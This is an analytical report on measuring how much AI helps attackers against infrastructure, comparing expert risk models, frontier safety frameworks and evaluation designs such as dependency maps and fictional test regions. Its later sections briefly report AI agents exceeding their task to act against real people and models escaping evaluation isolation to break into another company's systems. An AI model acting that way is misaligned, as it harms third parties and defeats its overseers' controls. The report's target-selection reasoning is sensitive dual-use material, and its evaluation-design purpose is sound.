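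The mapping studies come closer to testing whether AI can find hidden dependencies, but ArachNet relied on maps that experts had already made, and Nurjahan and colleagues mostly tested dependencies within single projects.

Success on Zero Energy may not mean that the same models would be good at finding dependencies, even though both tasks involve noticing what others have missed. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. Inside a network, a model can usually test a suspected weakness at once and try something else if the guess is wrong. An outsider who suspects a cross-system dependency usually has no such quick test, so skill at learning from rapid feedback may be much less useful.

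A realistic test of how well models find dependencies would probably also require access to public records, but testers have become warier of giving models open internet access. AISI used to allow it in some cyber tests because real attackers have it. In August 2026, the institute disclosed that agents had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened controls on internet access before resuming most of its work. Researchers could instead give a model a stored collection of documents, but whoever chose the documents would already have done part of the search.

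## Expert estimates of where AI helps along an attack

Tests on simulated networks show what AI models can do, but not how much more harm attackers would cause with them. Two groups asked security experts to help estimate this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI risk organisation SaferAI, presents numerical models of nine kinds of attack. The researchers found no single main source of uplift, but within an attack AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing damage. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind concluded that researchers test exploits heavily but neglect how attackers gather information and stay hidden.

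### Harm as a product

SaferAI's models calculate expected harm much as *N × P × C* does, but they split the number of attacks in two:

*expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*.

AI might draw in new attackers or let existing ones attack more often, and the split separates these two effects. To calculate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do, estimate the chance that each step works if the one before it did, and multiply those chances.

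Because the steps multiply, AI can help most where attackers fail most. Perfecting a step that already works 90% of the time raises overall success at most 1.11-fold (1 divided by 0.9), while perfecting one that works 10% of the time can raise it tenfold. SaferAI's model of a ransomware gang attacking small companies has these starting values:

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Most that perfecting it could multiply overall success |
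|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 1.67 |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 2.00 |
| Gaining higher access rights | 70% | 1.43 |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 1.54 |
| Locking the files | 80% | 1.25 |
| Getting the victim to pay | About 30% | 3.33 |

Multiplying these chances gives about 3.3%. An AI model that made all five technical steps certain would raise this about ninefold, to 30%, and no further, because the victim still has to decide whether to pay. That decision depends largely on the victim's money, backups and insurance.

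The other factors have no such ceiling and are harder to estimate. The model's most likely number of gangs is 10, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. If each gang makes 200 attempts a year and 3.3% succeed, that range gives about 7 to 260 paid ransoms a year.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that SaferAI relied on expert judgement because historical data are scarce. Victims often keep attacks quiet, and failed attacks leave few public records.

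SaferAI invited 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario. They estimated each factor's value if attackers had an AI model that could solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty, then discussed their reasons and estimated again. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in harm could be more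 than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, and they are least reliable for quantities such as damage. The simulated experts were also an odd panel for judging attacks on infrastructure, because none was an engineer who would know how a power grid behaves. They were a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer.

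The human experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate that was a third of the starting figure, which would imply that AI makes attackers less effective, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

### No single factor dominates

With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But part of the fall is probably an artefact. Some starting estimates had a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts often replaced these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

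Murray and colleagues divide the credit for an increase among the factors in proportion to the logarithms of their gains. If AI doubled the chance of success and quadrupled the damage, for example, damage would get two thirds of the credit, because quadrupling is the same as doubling twice. The leading factor differed between scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker never ranked first, partly because the simulated experts expected more frequent attacks to attract the police. This is weak evidence against speed as the main source of uplift, although AI that saves time could also attract new attackers.

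The paper's summary lists execution, impact and initial access as the steps where AI most increases the chance of success. Execution means running malicious code. Impact means carrying out the damaging act, such as locking files, rather than the size of the harm, so this finding does not measure cascades. The detailed results add two more leading steps, moving between machines and gaining higher access rights. The pattern is irregular, and in some scenarios initial access became less likely to succeed.

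In SaferAI's summary of the human estimates, the bottlenecks change as AI improves. Initial access is a major obstacle without AI and with late-2025 AI, but matters less once AI can solve every test task. Gaining access rights and moving between machines then become harder by comparison.

### The two infrastructure scenarios

In both infrastructure scenarios, skilled attackers, typically working for a state, enter an American electricity company's office network, reach its control systems and cut off power to customers. One company serves about half a million customers and the other seven to nine million.

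As AI improves, the number of attackers targeting the large company grows relative to the number targeting the small one. Most of this change comes between the AI of late 2025 and AI that could solve every test task. But successful attacks per year increase less against the large company than against the small one. AI may therefore lead more attackers to try larger targets without enabling them to succeed. Murray and colleagues call the picture complicated and suggest modelling the choice of larger targets more directly.

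For the large company, the simulated experts consistently wrote that the AI of late 2025 could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits. They expected AI that solved the hardest tasks in hacking tests to also manage real exploits, which would make attacks more likely to succeed. This is only weak evidence that exploits are the bottleneck, because the simulated experts had to judge AI by its scores on those tests.

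The scenarios also treat a target's importance mainly as a matter of size. An attack on a company with few customers could still do great harm if other infrastructure relied on it, and an attacker who knew this might choose it over a larger company. Comparing a small company with a large one cannot show whether AI would help an attacker find such dependencies.

### What past attacks would cost to repeat

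Rodriguez and colleagues began with what attackers had already tried to do with AI. They analysed more than 12,000 such attempts recorded by Google's threat intelligence staff and, together with other incident records, used them to choose seven representative types of attack:

- phishing
- malicious software
- denial of service
- intercepting communications
- two ways of abusing flaws in websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting
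- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about

Some researchers argue that AI's main danger is that it could make expensive parts of an attack cheap. To find the expensive parts, they asked ten security experts at Google what it would cost to repeat 13 past attacks, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of average skill would do the work without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

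The table gives the four costliest stages. Its last column shows how many more attacks the same budget would buy if AI made a stage free:

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Possible increase in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools of the attack | 9 | 36% | 1.56-fold |
| Gathering information about the target | 7 | 19% | 1.24-fold |
| Carrying out the attack's purpose | 5 | 18% | 1.21-fold |
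| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% | 1.11-fold |

If the top two stages were free, attackers could carry out about 2.2 times as many attacks. That is a modest gain for groups that can already afford to attack, though a lower price might also bring in groups that could not afford it before. The shares may not fit sabotage well, because eight of the 13 cases were espionage or data theft and only two were attacks on infrastructure.

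Rodriguez and colleagues also gave 50 hacking challenges to Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental Google model, which solved 11. It solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection and attribution, 11% of those about gathering information, and 6% of those about exploiting flaws. They concluded that AI showed significant potential in reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system once inside), which most tests overlooked. The scores support this conclusion for evasion. The model did badly at reconnaissance, so the conclusion there depends more on what attackers were using AI for and on the cost estimates.

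Newer data also show attackers using AI to hide. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 84% had used Claude to help evade defences and 67% to develop malicious software. Only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a network, but these users had the highest average risk scores. Such records show what attackers ask AI to do, which may not be where it helps them most. A hacker might ask for help disguising a program simply because the work is tedious.

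### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "bottleneck". SaferAI defines it as a step that often fails, and Google DeepMind defines it as a stage that takes a lot of time or other resources. Reconnaissance can take months and still nearly always succeed, so it can be a serious bottleneck by Google DeepMind's definition but hardly affect the chance of success. In its models, SaferAI sometimes sets the success rate of reconnaissance at 100% and assumes that better reconnaissance will show up as better results at later steps.

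The finding that AI helps with initial access also partly reflects the choice of tests. Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 benchmarks and used two. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench asks models to find, exploit or repair real flaws in software. Both focus heavily on exploits, but the study used them as the indicator for every factor, including the number of attackers and the damage. Human experts found it hard to judge from such tasks whether AI would be good at negotiating a ransom. They found initial access easier to judge because exploiting a flaw is one way to get in. In the online discussion of its summary, SaferAI acknowledged that relying on two benchmarks was probably the method's main limitation.

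Rodriguez and colleagues argue that researchers neglect reconnaissance and evasion, which could be true even if exploits mattered most. Their own cost estimates put preparing the attack's tools, which includes building exploits, well above reconnaissance.

### Where knowledge of dependencies would fit

Neither study estimates how much AI would help attackers choose a target based on the harm that would spread from it. SaferAI's scenarios fix the type of target in advance. The scenario about the smaller electricity company includes the power cut's effects on hospitals, telecommunications and factories, but only as consequences of the attack. Knowing about such dependencies beforehand could raise the damage per successful attack, but the simulated experts had to infer that damage from scores on hacking tests.

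SaferAI's models also assume that the factors are independent, which hides much of what such knowledge is worth. Take four invented targets, in two pairs:

| Target | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defended and vital | 1% | $100 million | $1 million |
| Poorly defended and minor | 10% | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| Poorly defended and vital | 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
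| Well-defended and minor | 1% | $1 million | $0.01 million |

The first two targets form one pair and the last two the other. Both pairs have an average chance of success of 5.5% and average damage of $50.5 million, so a model that treats the two factors as independent gives an expected damage of about $2.8 million per attempt for either pair. But an attacker choosing at random would cause an average of $0.55 million per attempt in the first pair and $5 million in the second. An operator who overlooks a dependency could easily leave a vital target poorly defended, having seen no reason to protect it.

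Cascades would also tend to produce rare, very large losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage probably follows this pattern and that people are bad at estimating extreme events intuitively.

Rodriguez and colleagues come closest to the question of hidden dependencies when they list target selection and "impact maximization" among the bottlenecks of zero-day attacks. But their experts made estimates for attacks on targets that somebody had already chosen, so the estimates leave out most of the work of choosing. Guru and colleagues point out that MITRE ATT&CK has no category for an AI agent that selects targets by itself, so analysts who sort attacks by its categories could overlook AI's help with target selection.

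One alternative is to ask experts to estimate total damage directly. A critic in the discussion of SaferAI's summary recommended this because experts could then account for attackers converging on profitable methods and defenders responding. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that estimating factors separately shows where the risk comes from. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts directly about damage from self-spreading programs. Their median estimate of annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, when they assumed that AI that could help create such programs was widely available. Experts can include cascades in such an estimate, but readers cannot tell from the total how much of the damage comes from cascades.

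### What later models have overtaken

SaferAI's estimates for the AI of late 2025 are now out of date. SaferAI assumed models like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the 37 Cybench puzzles it attempted, and an OpenAI agent that found 12.5% of BountyBench's flaws. By spring 2026, leading models were scoring close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare them, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Anthropic found that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when it came out. SaferAI's estimates for AI that solves every test task are probably a better guide to the present, but not an upper limit, because a model can keep improving after it has solved them all.

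Several judgements are out of date, as the scores are. Rodriguez and colleagues thought that AI mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough capabilities. SaferAI's simulated experts judged that it could not help much with sophisticated exploits. Neither judgement fits the models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range in 2026. The order of AI's skills has also reversed. Gemini 2.0 Flash was better at hiding than at exploiting flaws, whereas GPT-6 Astra was much better at exploiting flaws than at hiding in Irregular's tests. The two sets of tests differ, so only the order of the skills is comparable.

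The bottleneck arithmetic still holds, and it suggests that better exploits will add little further uplift once AI makes breaking in nearly certain. Any large further increase in harm would then have to come from steps that still often fail, from more attacks, or from more damage per attack, including by choosing targets that other systems depend on. This assumes, as SaferAI's models do, that defences stay the same. If defenders use AI to close the easy ways in, breaking in could become the bottleneck again.

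## What this implies for the design of uplift evaluations

The companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and publish frameworks that set out which results call for stronger safeguards. If a framework treats only the ability to break into systems as dangerous, testers have little reason to measure whether a model can choose targets.

### What current frameworks count as dangerous

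OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for hacking ability. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies against well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal".

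Neither threshold mentions dependencies. The last criterion leaves some room for target choice, since a model given only a general goal would presumably have to choose some of its own targets. But the criterion covers only well-defended targets and new strategies. A model would not meet it by choosing a poorly protected site that a whole region relied on and disabling it by ordinary means.

These thresholds have practical consequences. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, and that it was pausing some work on the model. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the first at that level, on 1 September. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes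 outlined in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security, and include no threshold for choosing targets.

The omission is odd because OpenAI defines severe harm by its consequences, as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The estimated cost of the 2003 North American blackout was far below that. An attack on infrastructure would probably need a very large cascade, or many simultaneous break-ins, to cause severe harm. Tests of exploits alone therefore leave out much of what connects a break-in to severe harm.

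OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It covers much smaller disasters, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Its definition of cyber risk includes AI that significantly increases the impact of an attack. But its examples of how AI might do this are finding flaws, writing and using exploits, and scaling up attacks, and its three tiers for grading models mostly describe the same abilities.

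The threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, is broader. A model crosses it by giving enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. An increase in any factor of *N × P × C* could be enough, so knowledge of dependencies would count under the current wording. But nobody can measure expected harm directly. Google uses what it calls early warning evaluations, which test particular threats and scenarios, so a model's skill at choosing targets would affect the result only if Google included a scenario that required it.

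The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic deals with legal requirements such as California's in separate documents, so it may have a cyber threshold there.

| Framework | What the cyber threshold measures | Target choice or dependencies | Consequences |
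|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Automated attacks and exploits | Target choice only by implication | In the definition of severe harm |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Similar abilities, in three tiers | Target choice only by implication | Mainly in the definition of the risk |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Added expected harm | Not mentioned, but could count | In the threshold itself |
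| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold in this document | None | None for cyberattacks |

Companies could close the gap without new thresholds. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed threat scenarios that include the attacker, the techniques and the estimated impact, and to identify the bottlenecks where AI could help. A company that did this properly for a power grid would have to estimate the effects on the grid's customers and ask whether AI could help an attacker foresee them.

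### Changing one input at a time

If an AI-assisted attacker causes a blackout in a test, the reason could be a better exploit, a better choice of target or a better grasp of the equipment. Testers can separate these explanations by changing one input at a time.

Stormbreaker is a US government testbed for evaluating AI models in power systems and other operational technology. U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that ordinary benchmarks vary only the model and keep the tasks fixed. Stormbreaker's users can also vary the instructions, tools, guidance or environment and measure the effect, which the department calls configuration transfer. In a second method, limit discovery, they make a scenario harder until the model fails.

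Testers could use configuration transfer to study dependencies by giving some attackers a correct dependency map and others none. They could also give some attackers access, meaning a working way into the controls of any target they choose. Suppose an attack succeeds if it interrupts a service beyond the system attacked, and the success rates are the invented figures below.

| | Without access | With access |
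|---|---|---|
| Without a map | 2% | 20% |
| With a map | 4% | 50% |

The map adds 2 percentage points for attackers without access and 30 for those with it. Access alone adds 18 points, and the two together add 48, which is 28 more than the sum of their separate gains.

There is no single correct way to divide those 28 points. Splitting them equally credits the map with 16 of the 48 points and access with 32. Using the logarithms of the gains, much as SaferAI does, gives the map a quarter of the credit instead of a third. Whether AI helps "mainly" by revealing dependencies may therefore have no single answer.

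The answer is clearer for particular attackers. A state team already inside several utilities would gain 30 points from the map and nothing from another way in. A criminal group with neither access nor the map would gain nine times as much from access as from the map. Evaluators should therefore report uplift separately for each starting position, since an average over all attackers would depend mostly on how many of each kind they assumed.

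The table shows how much a correct map helps attackers, but not whether AI can make one. Measuring that requires a third version of the test, in which attackers with access get a map made by AI. If 26% of them succeeded, the AI map would have added 6 percentage points, compared with 30 for a correct map. The success rate could also fall below 20%, because a bad map can steer attackers away from targets they would otherwise have hit by chance.

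Detecting small effects requires very large tests. Testers would need about 1,140 attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 4% at the usual level of statistical significance. For the difference between 20% and 50%, about 40 per group would be enough. AI agents can make thousands of attempts in a simulation, but trials with human attackers rarely have more than a few hundred participants. Such trials could easily fail to detect that a map helps attackers without access, even if it doubled their success rate.

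Limit discovery suits the separate question of how much information a model needs. Testers could remove documents from the model's library a few at a time until its choice of targets was no better than chance. If the model still chose well with only public documents, an outsider could use it to choose targets. If it needed operators' private records, the attacker would have to steal them first.

### What the unaided group should have

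The group without AI needs search engines, public documents, ordinary hacking tools and as much time as the group with AI. This matters especially in tests of finding dependencies, because anyone can look up many of them.

The most relevant human trial so far had no dependency task, but it shows how hard such comparisons are. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI with 157 people, half of whom had access to AI. Participants attempted three attacks from start to finish. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who completed an attack did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were generally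 too uncertain to rule out chance.

Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. When nearly everyone fails, a test cannot detect whether AI helps with the later stages, where knowing what to disable would matter. Some participants should therefore start with access already granted. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks. For novices, AI helped most with the first questions, perhaps partly by motivating them to continue. A test that starts halfway through would miss that help, so other participants should start from the beginning.

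The AI models also refused some requests from half of the participants who used them, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-ups to get an answer. The trial therefore measured AI with the safeguards an ordinary user would face, whereas AISI switched them off in its own tests on simulated networks. Both measurements are useful, but a low figure with safeguards on is weak evidence about how much AI would help an attacker who has found a way round them. The models in the trial, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are also well behind today's.

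Evidence about who gains most from AI is contradictory. The RAND trial hinted that novices do, but SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite, based on a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box. The competition had 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only ones. It is weaker evidence than the trial because teams that bring AI agents may differ from the rest in other ways. Testers should still report results by skill level, since an overall average could hide gains for one group and losses for another.

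Biology trials have used the right kind of control group, people with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory with either AI or only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole workflow, against 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on computer-based tasks, and novices with AI did much better than the controls and even better than experts. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the physical work may not fully explain why their results differ. Still, testers shouldn't assume that AI that helps someone plan an attack on a screen would help them as much at a working plant.

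Evaluators also choose which AI the control group may use. Google's baseline excludes generative AI, and one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk compares that risk with what attackers could do with existing tools, such as those of 2021. These baselines measure what AI as a whole has added, but they overstate what one new model adds, because an attacker without the new model could use an older one. A control group with freely downloadable models would show how much the new model adds beyond them. Google considers what other public models can do only later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

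Testers can let both groups work for longer to see whether AI mainly saves time. Suppose that 30% of the aided group succeed within a day. If the unaided group reach 30% after a week, AI has mainly saved time. If they reach 10% and stay there for a month, AI has supplied something they could not have got by working longer.

### Scoring the damage

Tests on simulated networks usually score how many steps or milestones a model completes. These scores can't show whether AI improves the choice of target, because breaking into a minor site may take as many steps as breaking into a vital one. The attack that stopped a turbine at a Polish heat plant would probably score higher than the one on Colonial Pipeline, although only the Colonial attack caused public disruption.

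A better score is how much service people lose in the simulation, such as customers affected multiplied by hours without service. Testers should count losses at the attacked system separately from losses elsewhere, because only losses elsewhere depend on how infrastructures are connected.

Testers can also measure target choice alone by leaving out the break-in. The model names a fixed number of sites, the simulation disables them, and testers record what else stops working. One baseline should be an attacker who picks the largest sites, since that takes no knowledge of dependencies. In an invented example, disabling random sites cuts off 10,000 customers, disabling the largest sites cuts off 60,000, and disabling the model's choices cuts off 66,000. The model's choices do 6.6 times as much damage as random ones, but only 10% more than the largest sites.

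Such scores depend on how accurate the simulation is. A simulation that only follows connections could reward choices that would do little to a real grid, as the power-flow tests by Hines and colleagues suggest. Testers could run the same choices through several kinds of simulation and give more weight to results that hold in all of them.

Cascades also make averages unreliable. If one choice in a hundred sets off a very large failure, there is a 60% chance that 50 runs will include none. One model might look safer than another by luck. Testers should run many more attempts and publish the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

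### Backups, operators and defenders

A simulation also needs the things that stop failures from spreading in practice, such as batteries, spare supplies and staff who can run equipment by hand. If it omits them, every dependency looks critical and a map of them looks more valuable than it is. How long a backup lasts also matters. A simulation of Italy's 2003 blackout that left out batteries would cut off the control centres during the collapse instead of during the recovery.

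Operators can worsen or improve matters, and Colonial's managers made them worse when they shut down a working pipeline. Testers could ask experienced operators to play their own roles, or repeat each scenario with cautious, slow and mistaken responses. The second option is less realistic but easier to reproduce.

Evaluations should include defenders in some runs and not others. Comparing the two would show how much of the uplift depends on nobody watching, which may be the situation at many small waterworks. Some defenders should also have AI, because a map of hidden dependencies that helps an attacker choose targets also shows an operator where to add backups. Google recommends fairly modest protection against theft of models that reach its cyber threshold, partly because AI could automate defence. Tests with AI on both sides would help check that assumption.

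### Counting false dependencies

A model that lists every conceivable dependency will find all the real ones, so testers need to count its mistakes. Limiting how many sites it may name is a simple way to penalize them, because each wrong site uses up a choice. Including some regions with no serious hidden dependency would show whether the model invents one. Testers should separately record proposed links that don't exist and those that exist but are harmless because of a backup. A model that mostly makes the second kind of error may need only better information about backups.

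False findings also waste people's time. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) summarises a study of people who used AI to work out how programs function without the source code. AI raised novices' comprehension to an expert's level, but its worst use was searching for security flaws, because false alarms harmed trust and performance. False dependencies could do more harm, since an outsider can't check them quickly. Some trials should therefore have participants act on the model's list of dependencies, so that testers can measure how much effort they waste on false ones.

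The answer key should also record how well hidden each dependency is, and from whom. A dependency might be stated outright in one document, or a reader might have to combine several documents to find it. The hardest dependencies to find appear in no document and can be inferred only from how the systems behave. Only success with these would show that AI can find what insiders have missed.

### Testing process knowledge separately

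To test process knowledge, testers should start every participant in control of the same simulated equipment, with the same general aim. One group would have AI, another an engineer's advice, and a third only manuals and a search engine. If the AI group did as well as the group with an engineer, AI would have provided expertise that attackers have often lacked.

The score should come from a simulation of the physical process, or from engineers who don't know which group produced a plan. Participants should also have working software. Otherwise a coding error could be mistaken for ignorance of engineering, as may have happened with the self-deleting program aimed at Israeli water plants.

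Adding process knowledge as a third factor, alongside the map and access, makes eight combinations. At 40 attempts each, the test would take 320, which is practical for AI agents but difficult for human teams. A human trial could be limited to the two or three combinations where the agents' results were most surprising.

### Would the tests create sensitive maps?

The most serious objection to these tests is that they need a detailed account of which failures would do the most damage. For real infrastructure, that account would be worth stealing, and a developer could use the tests to train a model to find more of these weaknesses. Clarke and Aftergood's dispute over Gorman's dissertation was about public facts, but a good evaluation would add private facts about backups and check the results.

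The tests carry a further risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during hacking evaluations and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI has since imposed stricter isolation on such work. Even so, it would be unwise to keep a map of real weak points where a capable model could reach it after testers have told it to attack things.

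The best way to test a model's ability without revealing real targets is to use fictional infrastructure. Testers can invent a region with its own companies, documents and equipment, and give it realistic engineering without copying any real place. The main weakness is that designers may include only the kinds of dependency they already know about. They can reduce this problem by making the region large enough for unplanned interactions and using a simulation to find them. AISI's Zero Energy network, for example, turned out to contain routes that nobody had planted. Fictional documents may also be tidier than real ones, which would make the model seem more capable than it is.

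Historical cases are more realistic, and testers know what failed. But models were probably trained on the accident reports, so a correct answer may come from recall. Changing the names is not enough, because a model may still recognise the sequence of events. Testers could also alter a fact that changes the answer, such as which site has a backup. A model would then have to reason to reach the new answer, because recall would produce the historical one. Accidents that happened after a model's training ended are better still, though there are few of them and a model with web access could look them up.

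A case is also safe to use only if the weakness no longer exists. An official report doesn't guarantee a repair, as the gas loop in Texas showed. Testers should ask the operator to confirm that it has fixed the problem, and choose another case if it hasn't.

Some questions may still require real data, such as whether results from fictional regions carry over to real ones. In those cases, testers could publish the scores and methods but keep the map and the model's answers private. AI companies' existing procedures for sensitive safety results could be a starting point, although none was written for infrastructure maps. Anthropic can redact its public risk reports to remove information that could help someone cause harm, but it commits to disclosing each redaction. When it requires outside review, the reviewers see almost everything and comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.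 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment for outside assessors and a disclosure period before they publish.

Secrecy makes results harder to check, as with Frenos' tests of unnamed models. Evaluators who withhold a map should therefore let an independent team rerun the scoring where the data are kept. The affected operators should see the findings first, because they can add the missing backups.
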